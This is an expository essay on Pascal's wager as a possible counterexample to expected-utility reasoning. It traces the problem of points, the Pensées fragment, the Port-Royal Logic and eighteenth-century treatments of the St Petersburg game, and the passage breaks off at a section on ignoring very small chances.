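# Pascal's wager as a counterexample to expected-utility reasoning

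## Expected utility and what would count against it

Pascal's wager is an argument for seeking belief in God. It comes from the notes of the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, which his editors published as the *Pensées* in 1670, eight years after his death. Pascal thought reason could not settle whether God exists, and he did not try to prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes his reasons as prudential rather than evidential. He argued that belief is the best bet because a chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite stake.

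Pascal needed a rule for combining chances and rewards into a choice. The modern form of that rule is expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose without knowing how things will turn out. Some later writers have used his argument against the rule. If it leads to the wager, and people who understand the calculation still do not want to act on the result, then perhaps the rule is wrong. Whether this objection works depends on what the rule is, what people use it for, and what sort of case could show it to be mistaken.

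### Decision tables, probability and utility

Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, introduce the rule with a bet on a fair coin. The bettor wins 10 dollars on heads and loses 1 dollar on tails, while someone who declines the bet gains and loses nothing. A decision table shows the options as rows, the possible states of the world as columns and the outcomes in the cells.

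| | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Decline the bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is for each option's expected value, which is found by multiplying each payoff in the row by the probability of its state and adding the results. For taking the bet, that is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The name is a little misleading, because a single toss brings either a gain of 10 dollars or a loss of 1, and 4.50 is only the average of these payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. In its simplest form, the rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which here means taking the bet.

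People agree on the probabilities for a fair coin, but they agree less about whether a particular boat will survive the winter, and less still about whether God exists. To use the rule in those cases, a chooser needs some way to assign a probability. The usual answer is that a probability is a degree of belief, from 0 for something the chooser is certain is false to 1 for something they are certain is true. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, argued that the odds a person will accept on a bet can measure these degrees. Suppose someone will risk 1 dollar to gain 3 dollars if it rains tomorrow, but will not bet at any worse odds. Their degree of belief in rain is then about one quarter, because at one quarter the expected gain (0.25 × 3) equals the expected loss (0.75 × 1). Other theorists read probabilities as objective chances, or as the degrees of belief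 that the evidence warrants. The arithmetic is the same on all of these readings, but the probability used in it may differ.

Money is a poor measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought a rich man would do well to buy it for 9,000, but a pauper who somehow had 9,000 ducats would be foolish to. Both men face the same sums at the same chances, so the difference must lie in what the sums are worth to them, and an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

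Decision theorists therefore replace amounts of money with utilities. A utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the chooser, whatever the chooser happens to care about, including other people's welfare. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes and the u's are their utilities. The rule is now to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If every dollar is worth the same to the chooser, expected utility and expected value rank the options the same way, so the verdict on the coin bet doesn't change.

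The sizes of the gaps between utilities must be meaningful, because the order of the outcomes doesn't settle which act has the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The best outcome is to leave the umbrella at home and stay dry, the next best is to carry it, and the worst is to get wet. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, carrying the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, carrying it scores 4 and leaving it scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4. The recommendation changes from carrying the umbrella to leaving it at home, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same.

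Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to give numerical utilities a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they have no preference. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

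The method assumes that the person values a lottery at its expected utility, which is what a sceptic might doubt. The axioms of the 1940s and 1950s were an attempt to justify that assumption by deriving it from simpler ones about preference.

### Why the rule looks right in ordinary cases

Expected utility can explain why people benefit from buying insurance even though most policies cost them more than they return on average. Suppose a household has a one in a thousand chance of losing a 300,000-dollar house this year, and an insurer charges 400 dollars for full cover. The expected loss is only 300 dollars, so going without insurance has the higher expected monetary value. But losing the house could easily be more than a thousand times as bad for the household as paying the premium. If it is, buying the policy has the higher expected utility. The insurer covers thousands of such houses,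 so it can value money roughly in proportion to the amount and make a profit, which means both sides can benefit from the sale.

Expected-utility reasoning usually counts against buying a lottery ticket. A ticket that costs 2 dollars and carries one chance in ten million of winning 8 million dollars has an expected value of 80 cents. Diminishing returns make the ticket an even worse buy, because the last million dollars of the prize would do less for the winner than the first. Some buyers also enjoy spending a few days imagining what they would do with the money, and the decision table should include that enjoyment. This correction begins to show how much the result depends on what goes into the table.

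A more general argument for the rule is based on long-run results. Someone who takes the coin bet a thousand times will almost certainly end up with between 4,000 and 5,000 dollars, close to a thousand times 4.50. The laws of large numbers guarantee results of this kind for repeated, independent bets. A casino can rely on them if it has enough money to cover a bad week's losses.

The long-run argument is weaker for an individual. People choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility points out, and it isn't clear why the average of a series that will never take place should govern a single choice. Many repeated choices also aren't independent. For example, one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. Even for a casino, the laws of large numbers make it only very probable that the average result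 will be close to the expected value. Pascal's choice concerns one life and one eternity, so the long-run argument gives little support for applying expected utility to it.

### Description, advice and consistency

People have used expected utility for quite different purposes, and a case that counts against it in one use may be harmless in another.

Economists often use expected utility theory to describe what people do. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that the demand for insurance is hard to understand without some formal theory of choice under uncertainty, and expected utility supplied one. As a description, the theory can be refuted by observing people who choose otherwise. Psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have observed this in many situations.

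Philosophers more often treat the rule as advice. Thoma's example is whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She puts the utility of the year at 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, gives each an even chance, and sets staying at home at 100 either way. The boat's expected utility is then 110, so she should go. Evidence about what people do has much less force against the rule as advice. People make mistakes in long division, and nobody concludes that the rules of division need revising. Thoma adds that a rule can be a sound standard for judging choices but a poor method for making them, if most people are bad at the sums and would choose better with a rougher method.

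The remaining use of expected utility theory is to test whether a person's preferences are consistent. On this reading, the theory excludes certain combinations of preferences but does not determine which ends a person should have. Consider someone who finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, they will trade it for B, then trade B for C, and then give up C plus a small fee to get A back. They end up with A again, having lost the fee. Many decision theorists take such a series of trades, called a money pump, to show that the preferences were at fault. Ramsey moved towards the consistency reading in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he gave up his earlier psychological account of degrees of belief and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

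The consistency reading makes a counterexample harder to find. Many of its supporters hold that utilities are only a way of recording preferences. On this view, a person who turns down a single bet has not violated the rule, because the refusal is part of the evidence for what their utilities are. Their preferences conflict with the rule only if they form a pattern that no set of probabilities and utilities could fit. Others think utility measures something real that the chooser has before any bet is offered, such as the strength of a desire. On that view, a single refusal can conflict with the rule.

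### Two ways for a case to count against the rule

The rule sometimes fails to give an answer. The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described one such case, the Pasadena game, in 2004. The player tosses a coin until it lands tails. If that happens on the first toss, the player wins 2 dollars; on the second, loses 2; on the third, wins 8/3; on the fourth, loses 4; and so on, with gains and losses alternating. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Added in that order, the terms approach about 0.69. But mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that reordering the terms of such a series can produce any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value. Someone who used the sums anyway could justify either paying to play or paying to avoid playing, depending on the order chosen.

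The Pasadena game differs from a tie. If heads wins a dollar and tails loses a dollar, playing and not playing both have an expected value of 0, so the answer is that either choice is fine. The Pasadena game leaves the chooser without any answer, whatever the chooser wants. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but people can disagree about how much this matters and whether such a game belongs in the theory at all.

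In other cases the arithmetic is correct but people dislike the result. Suppose someone is about to throw a dart with an infinitely fine point at a board. In standard probability theory, the chance of hitting the exact centre is 0. A bystander offers you a deal in which you pay 100 dollars if the dart hits the exact centre and nothing happens otherwise. The expected utility of accepting is 0, the same as for refusing, so the rule permits accepting. Accepting goes against common sense, because you could lose money and cannot gain any.

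Warren Quinn devised a case in which the rule seems to forbid too much. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds an electric shock too slight to notice and earns him 10,000 dollars, and he can never turn the dial down. At each setting he might sensibly prefer to go up one more step, yet still prefer setting 0 to the agony of setting 1,000 with 10 million dollars. No set of utilities can represent those preferences, because they are circular.

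A clear answer that people reject is weaker evidence against the rule than a breakdown, because they may have misunderstood the problem, or the table may have left out something they care about. The second defence is available too often. Quinn's man could claim that "setting 5, when the alternative was setting 4" is a different outcome from "setting 5, when the alternative was setting 6", and enough distinctions like this would remove his circle, or any other. If choosers may redescribe outcomes as they please, no preference can conflict with the rule. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if the difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. A rejected answer is therefore a counterexample only if people still reject it when they understand the problem and the outcomes are described fairly.

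Critics have made both kinds of complaint against Pascal's wager. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) lists infinite or unbounded value first among the four major challenges to expected utility, and a calculation that includes an infinite prize may not give a usable answer. Other critics accept that the answer is clear but don't want to act on it. Hájek and Jackson find it striking that decision theory began with the wager, one of its most controversial applications.

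Pascal accepted the rule of maximizing expected utility and asked his readers to change their lives accordingly. Someone who reads the wager as a counterexample rejects the rule because people are unwilling to live as it recommends. Logic allows either response, since an argument with an unacceptable conclusion shows only that at least one premise is false. The wager also assumes an infinite reward and a nonzero chance that God exists, and a reader might give up one of those assumptions first. The case against expected utility therefore has to show that the rule is the false premise, and that people's preferences, once they understand the calculation, can count as evidence against it.

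## Pascal's wager and its arithmetic, 1654 to 1670

Writers had recommended religion as the safer choice long before Pascal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the wager lists Plato, the early Christian writers Arnobius and Lactantius, and the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali among Pascal's forerunners. Antoine Sirmond, a Jesuit whom Pascal later attacked in print, came closest to the wager in a 1637 book on the immortality of the soul. In 1638 the English theologian William Chillingworth argued that "a probable hope of infinite and eternal happiness" could move someone to obey God, even if their faith fell short of scientific certainty. He also saw that people reason in much the same way about large worldly rewards. Pascal added a way of calculating how large a prize must be to justify a given risk, a problem he had worked on for gamblers in 1654.

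### The interrupted game

The Chevalier de Méré, a gambler with some talent for mathematics, had asked Pascal how two players should divide the money if they stop a game before either has won. The introduction to *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*, an English version of the letters that followed, traces the problem to Italian writers from 1494 onwards. Pascal took it up with Pierre de Fermat, a mathematician in Toulouse, and explained his method in a letter of 29 July 1654, which Pascal and Fermat's *Correspondence on the Problem of Points* (2009) includes in translation.

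In Pascal's example, each player stakes 32 pistoles (gold coins), and whoever first wins three rounds takes all 64. Each player has an even chance of winning each round. Suppose they stop when one player leads by two rounds to one. If the leader won the next round, he would have 64 pistoles. If he lost it, the score would be level and each player could fairly take back his 32. The leader is therefore sure of 32 pistoles. The other 32 depend on an even chance, so the players should split them, which gives the leader 48 in total and his opponent 16.

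With that case settled, Pascal could work backwards to earlier scores.

| Score when play stops | Leader's due if he wins the next round | Leader's due if he loses it | Leader's share | Opponent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 64 | 32 | 48 | 16 |
| 2–0 | 64 | 48 | 56 | 8 |
| 1–0 | 56 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

The leader's share is always halfway between what he would have after a win and what he would have after a loss. This is the expected value of his position, although Pascal did not have that term.

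Fermat reached the same answers by counting. At 1–0 the leader needs two more rounds and his opponent needs three, so four more rounds will settle the game. Those rounds can go in 16 ways, and the leader wins the game in 11 of them, so his share of the 64 is eleven sixteenths, or 44. The mathematician Gilles de Roberval objected that the players would often stop after two or three rounds. Pascal replied that they could play all four without changing the result, because once one player has enough wins the other can no longer catch up.

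These letters are about fair division, not whether to play. But a fair price for leaving a game is also a fair price for taking over a player's place in it, so someone can use the same calculation to decide how much to risk for an uncertain prize. Pascal used it that way in his notes on religion.

### Nothing to lose

The wager comes from a fragment headed "Infinite—nothing". The philosopher Ian Hacking described the manuscript as two pieces of paper with writing in all directions, full of corrections and afterthoughts, and parts of it are hard to follow. Much of the fragment is a dialogue with an unbeliever who keeps raising objections. Pascal answers with several arguments, and commentators usually count four.

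Pascal, in *Pensées*, starts from the claim that reason cannot tell us whether God exists. He compares the question to a coin that will land at the far end of an infinite distance. The unbeliever replies that the right course is not to bet. Pascal answers, "You must wager. It is not optional." A person has to live either as a believer or not, and putting off the question means not living as a believer.

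This forced choice leaves two options, and Pascal considers only two states of the world, one in which the Catholic God exists and one in which no God does. Denis Diderot objected in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well in the same way. James Franklin defends Pascal by arguing that decision theory applies to the probabilities a real person holds, and that Pascal understood which options worldly readers in Louis XIV's France took seriously.

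Pascal first argues that someone who bets on God gains everything if he wins and loses nothing if he loses. A decision table for this argument contains descriptions instead of numbers.

| | God exists | There is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Everything won | Nothing lost |
| Wager against God | Misery | Nothing lost |

The worst result of wagering for God is as good as the best result of wagering against, and if God exists, wagering for God is better. The argument requires only this ranking, so it holds for any nonzero probability that God exists. (For someone certain that there is no God, the two options are equally good.) It also doesn't depend on expected utility, so someone who rejects expected-utility reasoning could still accept the argument.

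The unbeliever objects to the table: "I must wager; but I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life requires sacrifices, and if God doesn't exist the believer has made them for nothing. Pascal can hardly deny this, because a few lines earlier he listed reason, will, knowledge and happiness among the things a person stakes. Once the table includes these sacrifices, wagering against God has the better outcome in the column where God doesn't exist. Ranking the outcomes is then no longer enough to decide between the wagers, and Pascal needs to weigh a possible loss against a possible gain.

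### Two lives, three lives

Pascal treats the stake as one life, the worldly life that a believer gives up. He supposes that the chances of winning and losing are equal and asks how many lives the prize would have to contain to justify the bet.

- With two lives to win, the expected value of the bet is (½ × 2) + (½ × 0) = 1. The bettor stakes one life, so the bet is exactly fair, and Pascal concludes that one "might still wager".
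- With three lives to win, the expected value is (½ × 3) + (½ × 0) = 1.5. This is more than the stake, and Pascal thinks it would be imprudent to refuse.

The actual prize, he continues, is an eternity of happy life, so the case for betting is stronger still.

Pascal's calculation treats two lives as worth twice as much as one. People could doubt this, as Bernoulli later doubted the same assumption about ducats. Someone content with his life might refuse to risk it at even odds for three lives. If he values three lives at less than twice the value of one, expected utility supports his refusal.

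The argument also assumes that God's existence has a probability of one half, which Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". Pascal's reason seems to be that the evidence favours neither side, but ignorance is a poor basis for even odds. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, and nobody concludes that half of all tickets win. Thomas Morris, who is more sympathetic, imagines someone who has evidence both for and against God and finds it evenly balanced. One half is a reasonable figure for that person, but the argument doesn't apply to the many readers of Pascal who would have chosen a different one.

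### Any finite chance of an infinite prize

The next argument, which most people mean by "Pascal's wager", removes the need for even odds. Suppose the stake is one life and the chance of winning is p. A prize of W lives makes the bet worth taking if pW is greater than 1, or equivalently if W is greater than 1/p. The prize must exceed two lives at even odds, and a thousand lives at one chance in a thousand. An infinite prize is large enough at any odds that leave some finite chance of winning.

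Pascal seems to say at one point that a person would be stupid to refuse to stake one life to win three, even with only one winning chance among infinitely many. By his own method, such a bet is worth almost nothing. He then states the conditions he needs, which are a finite stake, an infinite prize, and one chance of winning against a finite number of chances of losing. When those conditions hold, he concludes, "there is no time to hesitate, you must give all".

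Hájek and Jackson give the standard modern version, in which p is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite utilities.

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | Finite |

The calculation needs two rules for handling infinity: multiplying it by any positive number leaves it infinite, and so does adding any finite number to it. The expected utilities are then

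EU(for) = (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞

EU(against) = (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃), which is finite.

The argument has three premises: the utilities are those in the table, a rational person must give God's existence some positive probability, and a rational person must choose the option with the highest expected utility. Unlike the bet on three lives, which assumed a probability of one half, this argument allows any positive probability. But it requires an infinite prize, whereas three lives were enough at even odds.

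The unbeliever's objection about what he must give up now makes no difference. He can make f₁ as low as he likes, provided it is finite, and the expected utility of wagering for God is still infinite. He also can't avoid the conclusion by lowering p, unless he lowers it to zero or to a positive number smaller than every ordinary fraction. Multiplying by infinity removes all the differences that usually matter in a decision, including some that Pascal would want to keep. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same infinite expected utility as wagering for God outright.

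Commentators disagree about f₂, the utility of wagering against a God who exists. Some take Pascal's "misery" to mean damnation and set f₂ to minus infinity. Hájek and Jackson think this reading fits badly with Pascal's remark that God's justice towards the outcast is less vast than his mercy towards the elect. The wager's conclusion is the same on either reading, so Pascal could leave hell out of the calculation and rely entirely on the size of the reward.

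### A certain stake for an uncertain gain

Pascal then considers the objection that the stake is certain but the prize is not, and that the gap between certainty and uncertainty is infinite and so cancels out the infinite prize. He replies that every gambler gives up something certain for something uncertain, and nobody thinks gamblers unreasonable for that alone. The ratio of the stake to the possible gain should match the ratio of the chances of winning to the chances of losing.

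This amounts to the expected-value rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* demonstrate with a little algebra. Let f be the fair stake, W the total payout and p the probability of winning. A winner gains W − f, because he has already paid f. Pascal's proportion is then

f / (W − f) = p / (1 − p)

which simplifies to f = pW. The interrupted game makes a good check. A player who leads by two rounds to one has a three-quarters chance of winning the 64 pistoles, so the fair price of his place is ¾ × 64 = 48. Someone who bought it for 48 would stand to gain 16, and 48 is to 16 as three chances are to one. For an infinite prize no finite stake is too high.

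Rather oddly, Pascal then returns to even odds in his summary, saying that his argument has infinite force when the risks of gain and loss are equal, although he has just shown that they needn't be. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes say that he "squanders this insight".

The slip matters for using the wager as a counterexample to expected utility. Pascal offers his unbeliever something like a coin toss for eternal happiness, which a person who would never buy a lottery ticket might well accept. Many people dislike the wager because they distrust tiny chances of enormous rewards, but that distrust counts against the more general claim that any finite chance is enough, which Pascal needs only for readers who think God's existence improbable. A reader who accepts the even odds and still doesn't want to bet must have some other reason.

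### The man who cannot believe

The unbeliever accepts the arithmetic ("I confess it, I admit it") and asks whether there is some way to see the faces of the cards. Pascal points him to Scripture. The man then complains that he is forced to wager and is "so made that I cannot believe", a difficulty that is no longer about evidence or odds.

Nobody can believe something just because believing it would benefit them. If a stranger offered you a fortune to believe that Paris is in Spain, you could say the words, but you would still think it is in France. A rule for choosing between options can't require an option that the chooser doesn't have. The unbeliever's complaint that he can't make himself believe therefore shows that believing may not belong in the decision table, but it isn't yet a case against expected utility.

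Pascal therefore advises the man to learn from people who were once in his position and start with something he can do, which is to act as if he believed. Those people took holy water and had masses said, and belief followed. Pascal thinks the obstacle is the man's passions, since reason has already brought him to the point of belief, and that habit will weaken them better than further proofs of God would. Hájek and Jackson similarly distinguish wagering by believing in God from wagering by acting as if God exists or making a religious commitment. More people can make the second kind of wager. Its value in Pascal's table depends on whether it leads to real faith or whether God also rewards those who only tried, but any finite chance of either is enough for the calculation.

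The advice has its own drawback, since Pascal admits that these practices will "deaden your acuteness", in W. F. Trotter's translation. The original French, *vous abêtira*, literally means "will make you a beast". The unbeliever replies that this is what he is afraid of, and Pascal asks him what he has to lose.

This fear is closer to a counterexample than the inability to believe. The man accepts the calculation and could act on it, but he doesn't want to become the person that doing so would make him. Pascal regards this reluctance as a symptom that the treatment will cure. The man might answer that he used his judgement to assess the argument, and that he has reason to be wary of a conclusion that would require him to blunt it. Expected utility can include his dislike of the prospect only as a finite loss, which an infinite prize outweighs. To reconcile his refusal with the rule, he would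 have to value his judgement infinitely or deny that the prize is infinite.

### Gaining in this life

Pascal ends the fragment by denying that the believer gives up anything worth having. The convert will be faithful, honest, humble, grateful, generous and a true friend. He will miss the "poisonous pleasures" of glory and luxury, but he will have others, and Pascal promises that he will gain in this life. With the outcomes ranked from best to worst, the table becomes:

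| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Gain all (best) | A better earthly life (second) |
| Wager against God | Misery (worst) | An ordinary earthly life (third) |

Wagering for God now gives the better result whether or not God exists, and even its worse result is better than anything the unbeliever can get. Probability is again irrelevant, this time completely. The argument would work even on someone certain that God didn't exist, because that person would still prefer the better earthly life. It is hardly a wager, since the believer risks nothing.

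The argument now rests entirely on the premise that religious people live better, which has nothing to do with infinity. The only evidence Pascal offers is that the convert will see more clearly, with each step along the road, how little he had staked. But the unbeliever has to choose before he has taken any of those steps, when he may still value glory and luxury highly. If he accepts Pascal's description of the two lives, he has no reason to refuse the wager, whatever he thinks of expected utility. Otherwise, he must again weigh the infinite prize against a real loss.

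### Thunder and salvation in the Port-Royal *Logic*

Part of Pascal's reasoning reached print before the *Pensées*, in Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole's *Logic or the Art of Thinking* (1662). Both men were theologians associated with the abbey of Port-Royal, a centre of the strict Catholic movement known as Jansenism, and Pascal had written in Arnauld's defence. They published the book anonymously. Pascal may have written its chapters on probability, according to the biographical page *Antoine Arnauld*. The book was widely read, with 63 French editions and 10 English ones according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic*.

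The last chapter of the Port-Royal Logic is about how to judge future events. Arnauld and Nicole think that people consider the size of a possible gain or harm but overlook how likely it is. They describe a princess who heard that a falling ceiling had crushed some people and afterwards refused to enter any house until someone had inspected it. Other people buy lottery tickets because 20,000 crowns for one crown sounds like a bargain, though each buyer may be 30,000 times more likely to lose than to win. At those odds, a ticket is worth about two thirds of a crown.

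They correct this by considering the size and the probability together. If ten people each put in a crown and one of them takes the whole pot, each can gain nine crowns or lose one, and losing is nine times as likely as winning, so the game is fair. If an organiser first keeps a tenth of the money, each player is like someone who bets ten pistoles against nine on an even chance. They apply the same reasoning to fear. Many people are terrified of thunder, but at most one person in two million dies by lightning, and hardly any violent death is rarer. They conclude that fear of a harm should be proportional to its probability as well as its magnitude.

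Arnauld and Nicole also imagine betting twenty sous, a small sum, against ten million pounds or a kingdom. The bettor wins only if a child who arranges a printer's letters at random immediately produces the first twenty lines of Virgil's *Aeneid*. They think it would be foolish to play. This follows from the rule of proportion, because those lines contain several hundred letters, and the chance of getting them all right is far too small for even a kingdom to justify the bet. But they also claim more broadly that some successes are so unlikely that it is better not to try for them, "however advantageous" they may be. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rule of proportion, under which a large enough finite prize would justify the bet. They may have meant only that no real prize is large enough, or they may have thought some chances too small to be worth considering at all.

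In the Port-Royal Logic (1662), Arnauld and Nicole argue that any finite good can lose to a smaller one that is easier to obtain, but that no worldly benefit can equal an infinite good such as salvation. The slightest help towards salvation is therefore worth more than everything in the world put together, and the slightest danger of losing it matters more than all worldly harms. They apply this even to thunder, arguing that fear of the lightning itself is unreasonable, but that if the noise makes people think of God and death, they cannot think about these too much.

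A reader who would refuse a bet for a kingdom at the odds of a child setting Virgil's lines by arranging type at random must therefore accept a bet for salvation at the same odds. Arnauld and Nicole don't discuss how strange that may seem. They say that spending one's life on anything that doesn't help to gain eternal life is the greatest of follies, and that people who do so are foolish however exactly they reason about other things.

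On this view, indifference to salvation is the same kind of mistake as terror of thunder, a feeling out of proportion to the risk. The comparison has some force, because people do misjudge risks and often admit it when they learn the figures. Someone who hears that lightning kills one person in two million may still flinch at the next storm, but will probably agree that the fear is excessive and want to lose it. Pascal's unbeliever also accepts the figures, but he fears the cure for his indifference.

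## Early objections: small chances and extravagant promises, 1713 to 1896

Arnauld and Nicole thought a sensible person's hope for a gain should be proportional to its size and its chance. In the next century, mathematicians applied that rule to a simple game and got an answer none of them would act on. The game has nothing to do with religion, and every prize is an ordinary sum of money.

### A game with no fair price

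On 9 September 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent some problems to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who had written a book on games of chance. *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013) gives their letters in English. In one problem, a player throws a die until it shows a six. He receives one coin if the six comes on the first throw, two if it comes on the second, three on the third, and so on. In the next problem, the prize doubles with each throw, from 1 coin to 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Montmort replied that these problems were not difficult because one only had to add up a series, but he didn't add it up.

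Nicolaus then showed him what he had missed. Let x be the expected value of the game with prizes of 1, 2, 3 and so on. One time in six the player wins a single coin at once. The other five times he faces the same game again with every prize one coin larger, which is worth x + 1. So

x = (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × (x + 1))

which gives x = 6. When the prizes double, a failed first throw leaves the player with the same game at twice the prizes, worth 2x. The equation becomes

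x = (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 2x)

and its solution is x = −1/4. But a game that can only pay out cannot be worth less than nothing. The method fails because it assumes that x is a finite number, and adding up the series shows that it isn't.

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. His version became known as the St Petersburg game, after the journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed it ten years later. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 coin if the first toss is heads, and the prize doubles with each further toss.

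| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 1/2 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/2 |

The table has no last row, and each row adds another half coin, so the expected value is larger than any finite sum. By the expected-value rule, a player should therefore pay any price to play. Yet seven times in eight he will win 4 coins or less. Cramer thought that no person of good sense would pay 20 coins, and someone who did would get his money back only about once in 32 games.

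Pascal puts an infinite prize in one cell of the table, and a reader can object that no such prize is possible. In the St Petersburg game, however, every prize is finite, and the expected value is infinite only because there is no limit to how long the game might last.

In February 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli concluded that the just value of a gamble is not always the average of its prizes, which he admitted was "against our fundamental rule". He thought that people should count very improbable cases as nothing, however much they might pay. Montmort could not believe that the game was worth an infinite sum, but he could not bring himself to abandon the rule. For two years he kept promising a fuller answer and delaying it, at one point explaining that he was absent-minded and lazy.

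### What the prizes are worth

Cramer kept the rule but changed the values it uses. He wrote to Nicolaus that mathematicians value money by its quantity, but sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. He supposed that any sum above 2²⁴ coins, or about 16.8 million, would please him no more than 2²⁴ would. The first 24 rows of the table are then unchanged and add up to 12. From the 25th toss onwards, the prize stays the same while its probability halves each time, so those rows add 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1, making the whole game worth 13 coins.

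Cramer knew that his ceiling wasn't quite right, since 100 million coins would please him more than 10 million, though not ten times as much. He therefore tried assuming that the pleasure of a sum grows with its square root. The expected pleasure of the game is then about 1.71, the same as the pleasure of receiving 1.71², or about 2.9 coins, for certain. He thought this was closer to what people would pay.

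Daniel Bernoulli reached a similar theory independently and credited Cramer when he published it in 1738. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he took the utility of wealth to be its logarithm, so every doubling of a person's wealth adds the same utility, whether from 1 coin to 2 or from a million to two million. The number of times the prize doubles is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on, for an average of 1. For someone who owns nothing else, the game is therefore as good as one certain doubling of the first coin and is worth 2 coins.

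A richer player should pay more, because the big prizes are smaller in comparison with what he already has. The encyclopedia article *St. Petersburg paradox* calculates that, when the first prize is 2 dollars, someone with logarithmic utility should pay up to 20.88 dollars if he has a million dollars and up to 10.95 if he has a thousand. On this theory, even a millionaire should refuse to pay 25 dollars for the game, although its expected value is infinite.

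Nicolaus admired his cousin's theory but thought that it answered the wrong question. He wanted to know how much one player justly owes another for the advantage the game gives him. Two players who stake equal sums on a coin toss are playing fairly, even if the loser will suffer more than the winner will enjoy his gain. Pascal's method for dividing the pot in an interrupted game was also about fairness, and Nicolaus reasonably held that a fair price need not depend on either player's wealth. But the chooser's wealth clearly matters to the separate question of what to choose.

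Members of the Bernoulli family lost everything when a man named Muller went bankrupt, and Daniel remarked that they might have avoided this by following his principles. Nicolaus replied that if a merchant has a one in ten chance of going bankrupt, 1,000 coins lent to him are worth 900, and so are 500 coins lent to each of two such merchants. He agreed that splitting the money is better, because the chance of losing all of it falls from 1/10 to 1/100, but said that everyone knew this already without Daniel's theory. That is true, but the expected-value rule treats the two options as equally good, and Daniel's theory explains why splitting is better.

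Diminishing returns solve Cramer's version of the game but not every version. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the owner of the game can offset diminishing returns by raising the prizes. For a player with logarithmic utility, prizes of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 coins and so on, each the square of the one before, make the expected utility infinite again. Raising the prizes also works against square-root utility. It fails only if utility has a maximum, because no prize, however large, can then be worth more than that. Cramer's first answer, which set such a maximum and which he thought too crude, is therefore safer than his second.

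A ceiling on utility would also make Pascal's infinite prize finite, so its probability would matter again. But diminishing returns alone would not change the wager, because the square root and logarithm of an infinite number of happy lives are also infinite.

### Ignoring very small chances

Nicolaus thought people refuse to pay 20 coins for the game because they are almost certain to lose most of the money, and they treat "almost certain" as certain. He did not believe they refuse because they have no use for a hundred million coins; few of them think about such sums.

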